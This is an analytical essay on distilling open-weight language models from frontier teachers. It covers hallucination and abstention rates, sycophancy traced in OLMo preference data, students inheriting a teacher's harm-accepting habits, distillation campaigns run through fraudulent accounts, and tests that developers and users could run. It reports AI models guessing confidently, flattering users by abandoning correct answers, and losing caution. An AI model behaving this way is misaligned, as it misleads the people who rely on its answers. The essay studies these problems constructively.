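A developer could easily find and delete 30 censored answers about Taiwan. Filtering out a habit is much harder when no single example shows it. In the OLMo preference data, Blank and colleagues found only 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model gave up a right answer. They then removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 examples, using a method that had worked for other unwanted behaviours, but sycophancy fell only slightly.

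Tang and Yen looked for the signal in individual words. They marked the positions where the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next tokens. These were about 2% of the text and often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss reduced the difference in caution between the two teachers' students from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite, and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen. Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce it. A developer would need a second teacher with the opposite habit to find these positions, and much of the effect would remain after leaving them out.

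Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the difference either. DPO on general safety data made both Granite students more cautious. The harm-accepting teacher's student rose from 28.1% to 65.5%, well above the original teacher's student before DPO, but the original teacher's student also rose, to 72.5%. The harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student reached only 39.3% after DPO, still below the 45.6% that the original teacher's student had before any safety training. When Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's, the student also became more cautious, without a significant loss of accuracy.

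## What does this mean for open-weight models trained on frontier outputs?

Some small open-weight models guess at most of the questions they can't answer, and developers often train such models on a stronger model's output. Public test scores don't show that this training causes the guessing. Some leading closed models guess just as often, while one open-weight model with about a billion parameters almost never does. Many developers also keep their training data secret, which makes it hard to tell which models had a frontier teacher.

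### Named teachers and alleged ones

DeepSeek named R1 as the teacher of its six smaller models, and Qwen's developers described how they distilled the small Qwen3 models from the largest ones. In both cases the company owned the teacher and had released its weights. Other developers use teachers made by other organizations. According to Interconnects, Nvidia largely distilled its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight models, and the research institute Ai2 distilled Olmo from a mix of open and closed models.

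Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* describes how the company trained Qwen3-4B on outputs from GPT-5.2, a closed model, using a Microsoft Research method that allows a form of on-policy learning without the teacher's token probabilities. The student writes its own answers, and a second model, trained alongside it, rewards answers that could pass for the teacher's. This reward could well penalize an honest "I don't know" wherever GPT-5.2 would have answered. Qwen3-4B had already learned from a larger Qwen model, so a model's latest teacher may not be its only one.

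Most of the 2026 allegations come from American companies. According to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Anthropic disclosed in February that roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held 16 million exchanges with Claude, probably to collect training data. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google complained of a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Toner says all three American companies consider such activity a breach of their terms of service.

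These allegations are about what the accused companies collected. Even if every figure is right, we can't tell from them which released models were trained on the text, or on how much of it.

Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that by September American companies were warning the authorities about distillation, and China was threatening "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese models. Interconnects objects that training on closed models' answers has always been a grey area and isn't peculiar to China. The court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that Musk's own company, xAI, had distilled from OpenAI.

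### How much does the borrowed text matter?

Researchers disagree about how much training on frontier outputs contributes to a model's abilities. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that training on a stronger model's responses makes a new model more capable, and that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask the stronger model and how often. Lambert thinks distillation's contribution is shrinking.

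Both could be right about different developers. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, 17,000 worked solutions raised a student model's score on a mathematics competition by 40 points, so 16 million exchanges could in principle teach a great deal. But that student hadn't learned to reason at length. A developer whose model already reasons well, and who can check its answers automatically, probably has less to gain.

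The disagreement matters less for honesty than for capability. Gudibande and colleagues' student model had fully picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone after training on 20 million tokens. Even at 100 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would contain 80 times as much text. A model could therefore have learned little of its mathematical skill from a frontier teacher and still have the teacher's confident tone, unless later training changed it.

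### How often current models guess

Much of the public evidence on guessing comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools, and a grading model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

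$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Hallucination rates vary widely among closed models. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Later that month, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

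The next table compares open-weight models with a closed one on the previous, 6,000-question version of the test, whose scores aren't comparable with those from the new version. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September, those for the two Kimi models from Artificial Analysis (2026) in July, and those for the two small models from Artificial Analysis (2026) in September. Some of the numbers, including the whole last column, are calculated from the published ones and may be off by a point or two.

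| Model | Weights | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 67% | 24% | 73% | +43 | 74% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 46% | 28% | 51% | +18 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 33% | 26% | 39% | +6 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Open | 16% | 69% | 82% | −53 | 19% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Open | 8% | 20% | 22% | −12 | 29% |

Qwen3.5 9B attempts about 85% of the questions and gets most of them wrong. OpenAI's small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, does worse, with a net score of −63. MiniCPM5-2B, which has only 2.6 billion parameters, attempts 29%. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on that version of the test, at 1%.

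However, a model can abstain often and still be bad at detecting which questions it will get wrong. MiniCPM5-2B declines most questions, but about seven in ten of the answers it does give are wrong. If it could detect its likely errors, it would also decline most of the questions it now gets wrong.

The hallucination rate can also rise while a model becomes more reliable. It rose from 39% to 51% between Kimi K2.6 and K3, but wrong answers hardly increased as a share of all questions, because K3 knew more and had fewer opportunities to guess. An answer from K3 is therefore more likely to be true than one from K2.6. The hallucination rate describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so the last column is a better guide to whether to believe what it says.

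### Would a more careful teacher help?

If teachers differ as much as Argon and Astra, the choice of teacher could matter. Suppose two teachers each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first has a hallucination rate of 59% and gives about 24 wrong answers, while the second has a rate of 4% and gives about 2. Both abstain on the rest. A student that knows only 16 of the 60 correct answers then trains on everything one of the teachers wrote.

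The student can't answer 84 of the questions. The first teacher's data contain confident answers to 68 of them, and the second's to 46. Switching to the second, more careful teacher therefore eliminates nearly all of the false answers and a third of the confident answers to questions the student can't answer. But both datasets still contain confident answers to the 44 questions that the teacher can answer and the student can't, and even a perfectly honest teacher would answer these confidently.

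### Why the scores can't identify the cause

The models in the table differ in size, base model and later training, and their developers haven't disclosed all their data. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that two open-weight reasoning models may differ at once in their training signals, reasoning style and the computation they use to answer. The models also can't be sorted cleanly into distilled and undistilled ones, because a model may have had a teacher that its developers didn't name, and base models are trained on web text that includes a good deal of chatbot output.

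Some of the scores also count against the simple explanation that frontier teachers make small models guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Sol was a leading closed model with no obvious outside teacher, yet its rate was higher than any in the table. MiniCPM5-1B and MiniCPM5-2B, which come from the same developer, are 21 points apart. Later training and what it rewards probably explain much of these differences, as they did in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

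To isolate the effect of the teacher, researchers would have to start every student from the same base model. The forum study of mistaken identities did this with OLMo-3-32B, and a similar experiment could measure honesty:

1. Put every training and test question to the base model many times, to find out which ones it can answer.
2. Collect answers to the training questions from a strong teacher that often guesses, a strong teacher that often abstains, and the base model itself.
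3. Make a second version of each dataset with an equal number of abstentions, so that the number of abstentions can't explain the results.
4. Train several students on each dataset, to see how much they vary by chance.
5. Count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, separately for questions the base model could and couldn't answer.
6. Give every student the same reinforcement learning, then count again.

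If training on frontier answers leads models to guess, the students of both strong teachers should make more false statements than the self-taught student on questions the base model couldn't answer. If the teacher's own tendency to guess matters more, the two strong teachers' students should differ from each other. If the differences disappear after the final reinforcement learning step, a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning anyway needn't worry much about the choice of teacher.

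Researchers could do all this without a closed model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Qwen and gpt-oss among the models with permissive licences. Open-weight models also already differ widely in how often they guess.

### When the student sees only the polished answer

Developers of closed reasoning models often hide the chain of thought or show only a summary of it. A student model that imitates such a model learns from finished answers. Claims about how this affects the student's honesty are inferences from earlier results, not findings.

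Schulman's argument concerned facts that the student had never learned. Hidden reasoning may extend the problem to questions the student could have worked out. Suppose a user asks for 4,873 × 691, and the teacher calculates the product in its hidden reasoning before writing "3,367,243". A small student might reach the same result step by step, but the training example contains no steps, and the student can't do the whole calculation at once. From many such examples, it can learn that the answer has about seven digits and comes immediately. In the formula for behaviour cloning, the hidden calculation corresponds to *h*, the information that only the demonstrator has.

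The hidden part may also contain the teacher's doubts, as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning did in the Red Hot Peppers example. If a student is trained on the answer alone, its training data would include the assertion without those doubts.

Showing the reasoning wouldn't solve everything, because the doubts and false claims in it are the teacher's. But a student that has learned to work through problems might detect when it is stuck.

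A developer could also alter the reasoning its model shows. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how a teacher chooses its tokens. On two sets of mathematics problems, students learned much less from the teacher's reasoning, while the teacher stayed just as accurate. Students of Zhan and colleagues' sabotaged teachers seem to have lost the skill but kept the confident manner. If the same happens here, this defence against copying would make the copies less honest as well as less capable.

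Researchers could easily test the effect of hidden reasoning with an open-weight teacher, because they can see everything it writes. They could train one student on the teacher's full reasoning, one on a summary and one on the answers alone. The important comparison would be on problems the base model can solve only by reasoning, where an honest student would either show its work or admit it doesn't know.

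### What developers could disclose

A developer could list each teacher and its version, the training stage that used its output, and the amount used. Readers assessing honesty would benefit even more from knowing whether the developer compared the teacher's answers with what the student knew, and how many training examples contain an abstention.

Publishing the training data is better still. Lambert distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release their training data and code. OLMo is open-source in this sense, so Blank and colleagues could trace much of its sycophancy to pairs of answers from a large and a small Qwen model. Outsiders can't do the same analysis on a model whose data are secret. Nvidia releases much of Nemotron's data but not all.

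However, naming a closed teacher may amount to admitting a breach of contract, so some developers have a good reason not to name theirs. They could still publish how often their model answers correctly, answers incorrectly, or gives no answer on questions of known difficulty.

Hallucination rates need a clear definition. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same afternoon. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Different tests can produce numbers this far apart without either being wrong, but a buyer who sees only "2%" could easily misjudge how the model behaves when it doesn't know something.

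Benchmarking companies could publish more too. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, with a prompt that asks for a confidence score with each answer, but reports only accuracy. It could use the same outputs to measure how overconfident each model is.

They also influence developers through their scoring. Under the usual scoring, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Artificial Analysis' main index, however, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions correctly, gets 25% wrong and abstains on 25%. If it guesses on another 3% of the questions and gets two-thirds of those right, its index score stays almost the same. A developer who wants a higher score therefore has a reason to train this model to abstain unless it is at least two-thirds sure.

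### What users could check

A user can test a model's honesty without knowing anything about its teachers. One way is to write 200 questions from the user's own field, half of them easy and half about obscure details, very recent events or invented names, and to say in the prompt that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. The hard half shows whether the model guesses, and the easy half shows whether it declines everything. If 20% of the answers are wrong, the true rate is probably within 6 points of that. This is precise enough to tell a model like Qwen3.5 9B from one like MiniCPM5-2B, but not to rank two similar ones. The user can also ask for a confidence score with each answer and check whether the answers with high scores are right more often.

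Someone who has fine-tuned a model can also test it on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Across the 86 models that Artificial Analysis tested in October 2026, scores on the public and private questions were nearly identical on average.

Users should run these tests on the service they will use, because companies that host open-weight models often compress the weights or limit the length of answers to save money. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), 24 of 103 hosted versions scored significantly below the same model on the company's own machines. The index covers tool use, scientific reasoning and long documents, so it doesn't show whether hosting also changes how often a model guesses.

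### Good conduct can spread too

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that distillation can copy a frontier model's capabilities without its safety measures. But imitation can also pass on good behavior with almost no extra effort. Gudibande and colleagues' student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, and Tang and Yen's learned to avoid harm by training on ordinary science and mathematics solutions. A small developer that can't afford much safety training may get some of the benefit of a larger company's safety work this way.

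This works less well for abstention, which has to match the student's own knowledge. A developer can copy the method from others but has to create new labels for each student.

Open weights make it easier to find and fix honesty problems in a distilled model. Anyone can download the model, sample its answers as often as they like, read its token probabilities and train a probe on its activations. They can then retrain it to decline questions it can't answer correctly and publish the improved version. With a closed model, users mostly have to wait for the company to do this. Others can use the same access to retrain the model to stop declining, so a downloaded version is worth testing even if the original did well.
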